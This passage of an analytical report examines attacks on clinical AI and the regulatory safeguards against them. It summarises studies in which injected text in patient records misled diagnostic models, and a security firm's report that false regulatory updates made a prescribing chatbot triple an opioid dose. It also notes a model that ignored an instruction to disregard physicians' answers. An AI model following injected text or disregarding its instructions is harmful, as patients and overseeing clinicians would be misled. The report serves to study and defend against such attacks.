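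Limits on tools protected the diagnosis much less, because the application is supposed to write one. When the injected text was in the patient's record, attacks on the diagnosis succeeded 76.7% of the time before the redesign and 73.3% after. Kearns concludes that clinical outputs need a check independent of the language model. The study compared two complete designs, so it gives limited information about which change helped most.

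Medicine has some limits that could serve as independent checks. Kearns did not test them, but it is fairly clear what each could and could not stop:

| Fixed limit | Example of what it would stop | Example of what it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose | A tenfold overdose | A wrong dose within the normal range |
| Allergy check | Penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | Penicillin after someone has deleted the allergy |
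| Restricted drug list | An AI agent renewing an opioid | A poor choice between two permitted drugs |
| No power to act | Software sending a prescription by itself | A clinician approving a bad draft |

These limits don't depend on how persuasive the injected text is, but some depend on data that an attacker could change. A dose limit that adjusts for kidney function, for example, is only as reliable as the laboratory result it uses. The limits also have to be hard to bypass, because one that a clinician can dismiss with a click is just another alert, and clinicians override most alerts.

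Fixed limits are better at stopping a harmful action than at detecting that a necessary one is missing. None of the four in the table would help the cardiology patient, whose plan recommends no drug. A rule could help if it required a doctor to confirm with the patient any newly recorded reason for withholding a blood thinner. Each check would take a few minutes, so a hospital would have to reserve such rules for decisions with serious consequences.

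### Asking the clinician to judge first

Clinicians who record their own opinion before they see the AI's can compare the two. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order matters. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw a GPT-4 system's assessment first, while others answered first and then consulted it. The system could also list where the two opinions agreed and disagreed.

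Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources such as Google and medical references. They scored 82% if they judged first and then saw the AI's opinion, and 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who judged first, so judging first may lower scores when the AI is usually right.

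Physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 seconds when the AI went first. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute or so per case would add about 20 minutes to a day with 20 patients, more than the 16 minutes an AI scribe saves.

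The AI's opinion was also less independent when the physician went first. Physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's list then included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% of cases when it had not seen their answers. The model had instructions to disregard the physician's answers but did not always do so. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would therefore have to keep the clinician's answer out of the model's input.

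Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show whether judging first helps physicians reject wrong advice. After physicians consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The German dermatologists provide better evidence, because they recorded an answer first and kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Judging first should help most when an attack misleads the model but leaves the source intact, as with text added to a scan. A radiologist who had already reported a tumour would notice that the AI had missed it. If a letter had been altered, the clinician's first opinion would rest on the same false statement as the AI's.

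Software can also withhold feedback until the clinician has made a decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, that checks clinicians' work at points such as diagnosis and treatment. It shows green if no action is needed, yellow for advice and red if the clinician should review the decision. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI support at 16 Penda facilities, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers.

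Documentation and treatment planning improved with the AI, but the rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly (2.2% of visits with the AI and 2.0% without it), according to ReachMD. Under this arrangement, a manipulated output would have to change a clinician's mind instead of supplying the first answer. The trial didn't test whether one could.

### Showing claims beside their sources

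Another option is to show clinicians the evidence for each AI answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a retrieval system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers.

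Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they thought of the sources made a large difference when they had been right and the AI was wrong:

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept own correct answer |
|---|---|
| No source supported the AI's answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Showing sources seems to help clinicians notice when an AI misquotes an accurate document. But if someone has altered the document, it will support the wrong answer, and showing it may make clinicians more likely to accept that answer.

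The numbers are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see sources that did or did not support the AI's answer. Some may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing. But the gap is large, and it fits the MedMisBench finding that models are also easier to mislead with a claim that appears to come from an authority.

Checking a summary against its source can also reveal what the AI left out. *CARE* (2026) describes software that compares the two and flags source sentences that the summary may have wrongly omitted. In a small trial, the share of important omissions that reviewers found or were shown rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the software. Flagged omissions counted even if the reviewer did not act on them, so reviewers may have restored a smaller share. All three reviewers were clinicians who had co-written the paper.

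The flags could help against an attack that makes a model ignore part of a record, provided the same text does not also manipulate the flagging software. Review took about eight seconds per source sentence with or without the flags. At that rate, checking the summary of a 50-sentence letter would take nearly seven minutes.

### Warning users about AI error

A warning takes almost no time. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease according to which colour of cell was more common. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples, ten of which were of a type it always got wrong.

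In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten samples, compared with 20% for students told it was right 80% of the time and 13% for students told it was wrong 20% of the time. The last two descriptions mean the same thing, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. The warning did not make students noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right.

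A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in a second experiment, with 198 people recruited online. In a third experiment, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI, so the warning did not remove all the harm from bad advice.

These participants were not clinicians, and they could check the AI by looking at the colours. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis has no such easy check, and may follow the AI despite the warning. If a letter has been manipulated, a clinician who has been warned only that AI makes mistakes may compare the summary with the letter more carefully, find that they match, and feel reassured. A warning that letters and records can be altered would point to a more useful check, such as asking the patient, but Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning.

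### Reviewing later

A physician can review g-AMIE's interviews later, when convenient. Vedadi and colleagues tested this in 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Review took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text in an earlier study. Physicians approved the message to the patient in 93.3% of cases, sometimes after editing it.

Independent physicians compared the notes before and after editing and found that diagnostic quality improved in fewer than 7% of cases and got worse in 21.7%. According to the researchers' reading of the edits, the physicians who edited the notes did consistently correct details that the AI had made up. They could check the note against the interview transcript, but this would not reveal a false statement by the patient, because it would appear in both.

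Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes. In interviews, they said the set-up gave them too little opportunity to contact the patient directly, which is the most important check when a record may be false. The delay before the physician reviews the case could be useful if the clinic used it to obtain a pharmacy record or a clean copy of a letter. In this study, the physicians had only what the AI had collected.

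The time saved also depends on how much physicians feel they must check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 patient reports and rated them about as good as their own. They reported no significant time saving, because they were responsible for the final report and still had to verify everything in it.

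## When do regulators count clinician review as a safeguard?

US law leaves some decision support software unregulated partly because a clinician can check the basis for its recommendations. In the EU, makers of high-risk medical AI will have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Utah let an AI agent renew prescriptions on the condition that a doctor review each of its first renewals before it goes to a pharmacy. None of these rules sets a minimum for how many wrong outputs reviewers must catch.

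### The four US criteria

Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Decision support software now falls outside the definition if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, explains how it applies these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it reissued on January 29.

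| To be exempt, the software must | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Not process a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Software that marks abnormalities on a scan |
| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline | Software that analyses a file of a patient's genetic variants (this also fails the first criterion) |
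| 3. Support or give recommendations to a health professional | An app that calculates a diabetic patient's own insulin dose |
| 4. Let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them | Software that ranks depression treatments but does not provide the full studies behind the ranking |

Image classifiers fail the first criterion, so they remain devices even if a radiologist carefully reviews their results. Chat assistants that give patients recommendations fail the third criterion. Software that analyzes text and advises clinicians can qualify as non-device software. FDA's examples include help with discharge papers, alerts about drug allergies, and treatment options for conditions such as heart failure.

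The cardiology clinic's software, which summarises referral letters and drafts plans, could probably qualify too if it showed the doctor the letter and the guideline behind each plan. Its developer could then sell it without the FDA's permission and would not have the cybersecurity duties that apply to cyber devices. The exemption therefore favours the kind of tool that an attacker may be able to mislead with one ordinary sentence.

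### The clinician's part in the exemption

The fourth criterion provides much of the argument for not regulating this software. If clinicians can see why the software recommends a drug and decide for themselves, a software error should reach the patient only if the clinician misses it, so the clinician's review partly replaces a regulator's.

The legal test, however, depends on what the developer intends, not what clinicians do. The software must be "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review, and a developer can show this through design and labelling. FDA recommends that developers state who should use the product and for which patients, identify the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also include relevant patient facts and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. Developers may use other methods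 that also enable independent review.

FDA adds that "in some cases" a developer may need usability testing to find out whether a product meets the criterion. This is the closest FDA comes in the guidance to asking for evidence that clinician review works. FDA does not specify which cases need testing or what result is good enough, so a developer could test whether clinicians understand the screen without testing whether they reject a wrong recommendation.

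The clinician has "sufficient time and training" to examine the guidelines or studies in FDA's examples of software that meets the criterion. Clinicians often lack that time in routine work. FDA also lists drug allergy alerts as an example of software that can be exempt, but some prescribers seem to dismiss these alerts almost automatically, as at the Alabama hospital.

### What FDA changed in 2026

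FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026. The law firm Cooley reviewed the changes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. On January 29, FDA made a minor correction, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages.

The most significant change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This does not change the legal definition, and FDA still considers that software giving one specific output or directive fails the third criterion.

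One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In several other examples, a health professional has to review, revise and finalise the output. The change therefore relies more on the reviewer, who may see no alternatives. But the old rule may not have offered much protection, since radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list of diagnoses often repeated its wrong first choice.

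FDA still excludes software for urgent decisions from its new leniency, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can benefit from the leniency, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device, as does a sepsis alarm. The exclusion depends on the urgency of the decision, so it does not cover a non-urgent decision made by a clinician who is short of time because they have 40 more drafts to read.

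FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. It says the bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have enough time to consider other information adequately. Cooley calls this part of the guidance controversial, since doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and notes that FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Newer evidence gives more reason for concern, but it also suggests that excluding urgent uses is not enough, because radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, which rarely require an immediate decision.

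### What FDA assumes about sources

FDA allows exempt software to draw on patient information and on clinical studies, guidelines and similar material that someone has independently verified as "accurate, reliable, not omitting material information, and supported by evidence". In one example, software loses FDA's leniency if it bases a diagnosis on information that no one can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources".

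This should count against a tool that bases its advice on any web page it finds. It is less useful against a tampered copy of a real guideline, which could keep the original title, date and publisher. Peer review is not a guarantee either, since a peer-reviewed journal article cited bixonimania, an invented disease.

The guidance does less to address false patient records. FDA recommends that developers set data quality requirements and show clinicians any corrupted values, but it does not ask developers to confirm that a letter arrived as its author wrote it. The false bleed in the cardiology letter is neither missing nor obviously corrupted. The cardiologist could review the whole basis for the recommendation and find that it supports the plan. The software would then meet the fourth criterion even though the review missed the false bleed. Seeing the source could even make the error more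 persuasive, as the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues suggests.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and does not treat it as a reason to exempt them. Article 14 obliges developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

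The article also requires developers to supply a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, a tendency it calls automation bias. Awareness seems to help, but flawed recommendations still lowered the scores of physicians trained to evaluate AI output.

Article 14 may be stronger than the US criterion because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". If a developer gives clinicians all the right information but has evidence that they still approve most wrong outputs, it would be hard to argue that they can oversee the system effectively. An assessor could reasonably ask for a study in which clinicians review seeded errors or manipulated inputs, but Article 14 does not specifically require one and sets no pass mark.

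A separate article of the European Union's AI Act, as amended by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers training. Developers and organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could therefore meet this duty by offering a course, without checking whether its reviewers had become better at catching errors.

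### When the duty reaches medical devices

Article 14 does not yet apply to any medical device. The amendments, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules by a year, to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Standalone high-risk systems have until December 2, 2027. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to countries being slow to set up enforcement authorities.

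Many products may remain exempt from the duty even after 2028. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after the rules take effect. A separate provision covers systems intended for public authorities. A device that a private clinic bought in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without having to meet Article 14.

The amendments moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime but left medical devices in it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside organisation (a notified body). Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says the existing device assessment will include the AI Act's requirements, so the developer won't need a separate one.

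Two further changes could narrow the duty before it takes effect. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where developers can follow device law instead of certain AI Act requirements, possibly including Article 14. It can do this only where device law protects people at least as well, and the overall level of protection must not fall. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the AI Act would then apply to devices only to a limited extent.

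The EU has a legal standard that could require evidence of effective review, but it is still uncertain when the standard will fully apply, and there is no agreed way yet to measure whether review is effective.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

A regulator can make clinician review a condition of using a particular product, as Utah did with Doctronic's service. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, so Utah agreed not to enforce some of its own rules against Doctronic. The parties signed the agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025. It ran for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to another 12. The service launched in January 2026.

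Under the agreement, patients photograph a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software compares the details with national pharmacy records and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health.

The pharmacy records are a good defence against a doctored photograph because the patient can't edit them, but they can't confirm that the patient has had no side effects. A patient who wanted to avoid an appointment could deny a worrying symptom, and the reviewing doctor might have no record that contradicted the denial.

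The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy planned new measures for each of the pilot's three phases:

| Phase | Doctors' review | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between doctors and AI; technical success |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
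| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Patient satisfaction; time taken to renew |

The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but gives no target figures. Pharmacists provide another check in every phase, because the company must tell them that a renewal came from an AI system.

Agreement between doctors and the AI is a poor measure of how well the doctors review, because doctors who approved every recommendation without reading it would have an agreement rate of 100%. Utah's rate of 91% does show that the doctors did not approve everything. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it knew of no serious safety incidents. The company had rated the cases in which doctors and the AI disagreed as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Those cases do not include any faulty recommendations that the doctors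 approved.

### How the state weighed review against better records

A reviewing doctor can catch more errors with access to the patient's full medical record. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to require such access. It acknowledged that pharmacy records lack lab results, blood pressure trends and notes from recent visits, and that this information matters most for long-term conditions, the pilot's focus.

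The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and note why any declined. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little checking. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone.

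This is a reasonable argument for comparing the AI with ordinary care instead of ideal care. But it also means that a doctor's approval of a renewal may be a weak check. One of the office's reasons for not requiring full records was that doctors review every renewal in phase 1. That reason will no longer apply in phase 2, when doctors will see renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy.

Another reason the memo gave was that the approved list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it then proposed laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, for example, would need current results on file before a renewal, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, and a doctor's review twice a year after that. The chatbot would also ask about signs of bleeding and refer anyone who reported one to a doctor. The office wanted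 to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

These proposals would protect against manipulated inputs better than another signature would. A patient can give a false answer about bleeding more easily than they can fake a kidney test result that the laboratory sends directly.

### The dispute over the chatbot

In March 2026, Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, researchers gave the chatbot false regulatory updates, and it then tripled a dose of the opioid OxyContin, described methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment, and claimed that the authorities had suspended Covid-19 vaccines. Mindgard said it had contacted Doctronic twice in January and that Doctronic's support desk closed the ticket both times.

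Axios also reported that a malicious user could influence the medical summaries the chatbot writes. This finding is the most relevant to clinician review, because a doctor who relies on such a summary would be reading the attacker's version of the case. An omitted symptom would be harder for the doctor to notice than an absurd opioid dose.

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested a different system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said the Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases, and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It cannot change a dose or renew a drug outside its approved list, which contains no controlled drugs. He also said misleading text from a chatbot "doesn't authorize a prescription", and that the manipulation had affected only one session.

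Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said the company could not prove or disprove that another version existed. Utah's AI office supported Doctronic's account. It said it had known about such risks before the pilot began and had therefore required several layers of safeguards, including review by doctors.

The company's reply is convincing about OxyContin. If the software works as Pavelle described, nothing a patient types could produce that prescription, whether or not a doctor was paying attention. The reply is less convincing about drugs on the list, because a patient trying to renew an unsuitable one would need to manipulate only their own session, and could do so by giving a false answer to an ordinary question about symptoms. Mindgard did not test this on the Utah system, so its report does not show that such an attack would work there.

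### Doctors' objections

Some doctors objected to the pilot before Mindgard's findings and others afterwards. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in March to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, said its members had learned of the programme from the news. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the programme.

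In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, argued in a letter to the licensing board that agreement between doctors and the AI does not by itself prove that the AI is safe to work alone. The college wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves renewals. It urged the board to oppose, until such evidence exists, any move to renewals without a doctor's prior approval.

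The college also warned that automation bias could lead clinicians to trust the AI too much. This complicates its case for keeping doctors in charge, since such trust would make them a weaker safeguard. In its letter, the college asks for tests of the AI system but not of the doctors who review its decisions.

### Who is responsible when review fails?

A rule that relies on clinician review tends to make the clinician responsible for the result. Under the US exemption, the software only informs the clinician's decision. If the cardiologist withheld a blood thinner because of the altered letter, the cardiologist's signature would be on the plan, even though the software had repeated a false statement and FDA had never assessed the software. The guidance does not settle who would be liable.

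Utah agreed not to discipline a Doctronic provider who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had not looked at it. It is less clear whether the wording protects a doctor who reviews a renewal in phase 1, since that doctor is more than the named prescriber.

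Patients can still sue the company, but it tried to use its terms of service to limit what they could recover. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic wrote in the terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at US$200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memo, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals under the pilot. In June, the American College of Physicians still considered liability unresolved.

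Federal responsibility is also unclear. FDA's guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and some experts think Doctronic's system needs FDA oversight. Doctronic considers the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought FDA's permission. FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

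### Where the pilot stands

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in early July 2026, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, ABC News reported. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. No extension or move to phase 2 appears to have been publicly announced.

Utah has expanded its wider programme. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that it also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies.

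Phase 1 is a good opportunity to test the reviewing doctors, because they see each case before the pharmacy does. The state could add invented cases with known faults, such as a summary that leaves out a symptom the patient reported, and count how many the doctors stop. The published agreement does not call for this.

Even a small test could show that doctors were missing many errors, which the agreement rate can't show. If they caught 15 of 30 planted errors, for example, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The reviewing doctors are Doctronic's employees, so someone outside the company would need to choose the errors and keep them secret.

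## What do medical device cybersecurity rules require?

US law requires makers of most connected medical devices to plan for security flaws, release patches and list the software inside each device. The EU's AI Act has stronger requirements on attacks specific to AI, but they will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Cybersecurity rules mainly protect devices and the connections between them, so they would do little about a false statement in a genuine referral letter. Much of the US software that reads such letters also falls outside the rules.

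### What counts as a cyber device

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. Under the section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a cyber device is a medical device that:

- includes software that its maker has validated, installed or authorised;
- can connect to the internet; and
- has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

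FDA reads the second condition broadly in its February 3 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). A device with Bluetooth or a USB port meets it, even if the maker never intended the device to connect to the internet.

The duties in section 524B begin when a company applies to FDA for permission to sell a device, or to change one in a way that needs a new application. Some devices need no application, so the section does not cover them. The health secretary can also exempt types of device.

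### Binding duties and recommendations

Section 524B leaves most of the detail to FDA, whose guidance is not binding. The guidance uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law.

| Subject | What section 524B requires | What FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them, with a procedure for disclosing them | Named staff, a timeline for patches, and repeat testing at regular intervals, such as yearly |
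| Design | Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | A threat model, a security risk assessment, and tests that include attempts to break in |
| Patches | Regular updates for known unacceptable flaws, and updates as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks | Tracking the share of flaws patched and the time each patch takes |
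| Software inventory | A list of components, including commercial and open-source ones | Each component's level of support and the date support ends |

A maker that neglects the design or patching duties commits a prohibited act under the law. The recommendations also have some force, because FDA can ask for more evidence and refuse to clear a device if the answer is inadequate. Separate, binding quality rules require device makers to manage risks and validate their software. The February guidance mostly updated references to those rules and mandates no specific technical measures, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

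The FDA assesses devices, including those with AI, against five security objectives. Information should come from a known source without unauthorised changes (authenticity), and people and programs should be able to do only what they are permitted to do (authorisation). The device should stay available, keep sensitive data confidential, and accept secure and timely updates.

A threat model is an analysis of how someone could attack a system and what would prevent it. FDA recommends that it cover the whole system, including connections to hospital networks, and suggests assuming an attacker controls the network and can alter data in transit. Makers should also explain how they would handle an attack that could harm many patients, such as one that restarted every bedside monitor at once. A tampered guideline that changed advice for hundreds of patients could raise the same concern.

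FDA says makers should consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness, rather than calculate how likely an attack is, because past data can't predict that likelihood. This approach suits manipulated inputs, since nobody knows how common they are. A maker who considered an attack that adds a sentence to a letter would have to rate it as easy.

FDA's approach to updates suits AI less well. It asks for less documentation of changes it considers unlikely to affect cybersecurity, including algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connectivity. But a new model can be easier to mislead than the old one, as GPT-5 was when researchers gave it invented medical details. If a maker retrained a model and treated this as an algorithm change, FDA might not see new tests of how well the model resisted manipulated inputs. FDA does say it will consider known security concerns for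 any type of change.

A device maker that can't remove a risk may transfer it to the user, for instance by telling clinicians to confirm important facts with the patient. FDA recommends that the maker first assess the risk and explain it to users, and consider testing whether they can manage it. A maker that relies on clinicians to catch manipulated inputs therefore has a reason to show them examples and count how many they catch. FDA does not require this test or set a passing score.

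### FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

FDA addressed attacks on AI more specifically in a draft it published in January 2025. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the risks that makers of cyber devices should address under the draft: data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift.

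Some of these threats concern secrecy, such as extracting training data from a model. Others, such as drift, can happen without an attacker. Poisoning and evasion are closest to the attacks on clinical AI described earlier. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* summarises FDA's description of data poisoning as the deliberate injection of inauthentic or maliciously modified data. That wording is not limited to training data, so it might cover a false statement in a letter.

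In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input to make a model misclassify it, for example by altering a scan so that an image classifier misses a tumour. Evasion is one of 15 types of threat in a 2025 report by AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. FDA has recognised the AAMI report. Hogan Lovells says FDA's recommended defences include input checks, anomaly detection, training on attack examples and continuous performance monitoring.

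The draft was still not final in October 2026 and is marked "Not for Implementation". FDA put the final version on the lower-priority B-list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. It has since made the guidance a top priority for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

FDA reviewers already ask about these threats. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in AI-specific cybersecurity questions, including some about data poisoning. Some of the questions were about products that do not connect to the internet and have only a USB port.

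Prompt injection appears in a newer document with even less legal force, a discussion paper on generative AI devices that FDA (2026) published on August 18 and opened for comment until October 19. FDA says on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is for discussion only and is not draft or final guidance. One of the paper's ten proposed groups of tests would check whether a device stays within its intended scope despite prompt injection, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance.

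That test would catch a medical chatbot that an attacker had repurposed. It might not catch the false report of a bleed in the cardiology letter, because software that summarised the letter and advised against a blood thinner would be doing the job its maker intended.

### European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting system vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against data poisoning and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

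The article sets no maximum attack success rate. It will apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028, with the same possible exceptions as the human oversight duty in Article 14.

Until then, cybersecurity duties for medical AI come mainly from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software in line with the state of the art, including in information security. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the devices from working as intended, and specify the IT security measures that users need.

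The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, explains these duties in its guidance MDCG 2019-16. The guidance covers secure design, risk management, testing and monitoring after sale. Like FDA's guidance, it is not binding. It offers little specific help with prompt injection because the group first issued it in December 2019, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT.

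EU device law covers some software that US law exempts, because it has no general exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a device and needs an outside assessment. The cardiology clinic's tool, which drafts treatment plans, would probably be a device in the EU even if it qualified for the US exemption.

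RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators are still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

### A false statement in a genuine letter

Suppose someone at the family doctor's practice adds the false bleed to the cardiology letter before the practice sends it. The letter then reaches the clinic from the right sender through the normal encrypted channel. Suppose also that the clinic's software is a cyber device and its maker has followed all of FDA's recommendations.

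| Safeguard | Would it stop the false statement? |
|---|---|
| Access control at the clinic | No. The letter comes from an approved sender |
| Access control at the family doctor's practice | Only if the person had no permission to edit the letter |
| Encryption | No. It protects the letter in transit, after the change |
| Digital signature | No, if the practice signed the letter after the change |
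| Software inventory | No. It lists programs, not the contents of letters |
| Checks on data format and safe ranges | No. The statement is an ordinary sentence |
| Activity logs | No, but the practice's log might later show who made the change |

FDA recognises this limit, noting that cryptographic authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". A signature could still have exposed the change if someone had altered the letter on its way to the clinic. An attacker would then have to make the change earlier or persuade the patient or practice to supply the false information.

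Patching would not help much either. An engineer can repair a flaw that lets a stranger into a database, but the software has to accept most of what letters contain. The maker could have the software compare letters with the medication list, which might catch this statement but not every plausible lie.

Section 524B does not mention threat models, so it does not explicitly require one that covers the letter. FDA arguably recommends one, since its guidance calls for a threat model of the whole system and names electronic medical records among the connections to consider. But FDA's examples mostly concern intruders, malware and altered transmissions. A manufacturer could decide to trust any letter from an authenticated sender and leave clinicians to judge whether its contents are true. An FDA reviewer could question that decision, but the guidance does not clearly rule it out.

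The definitions of attacks on AI leave the same doubt. Evasion means causing a model to misclassify something, and Article 15 refers to inputs that cause a model to make a mistake, but a model that reports the false bleed has summarised the letter correctly. It is also unclear whether an employee with permission to edit the letter, or a patient who lies to an intake chatbot, counts as an unauthorised third party. Hidden text that makes a model ignore a tumour fits both definitions much better.

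FDA describes cybersecurity as a responsibility that makers share with hospitals, clinicians and patients. There is a reasonable case for limiting the maker's share, because a software company can't know whether a patient once had a bleed. But the maker decides whether its software shows where each claim came from or flags a conflict with the medication list. If its threat model had to include false content from trusted senders, the maker would at least have to explain those choices.

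### Who is left uncovered?

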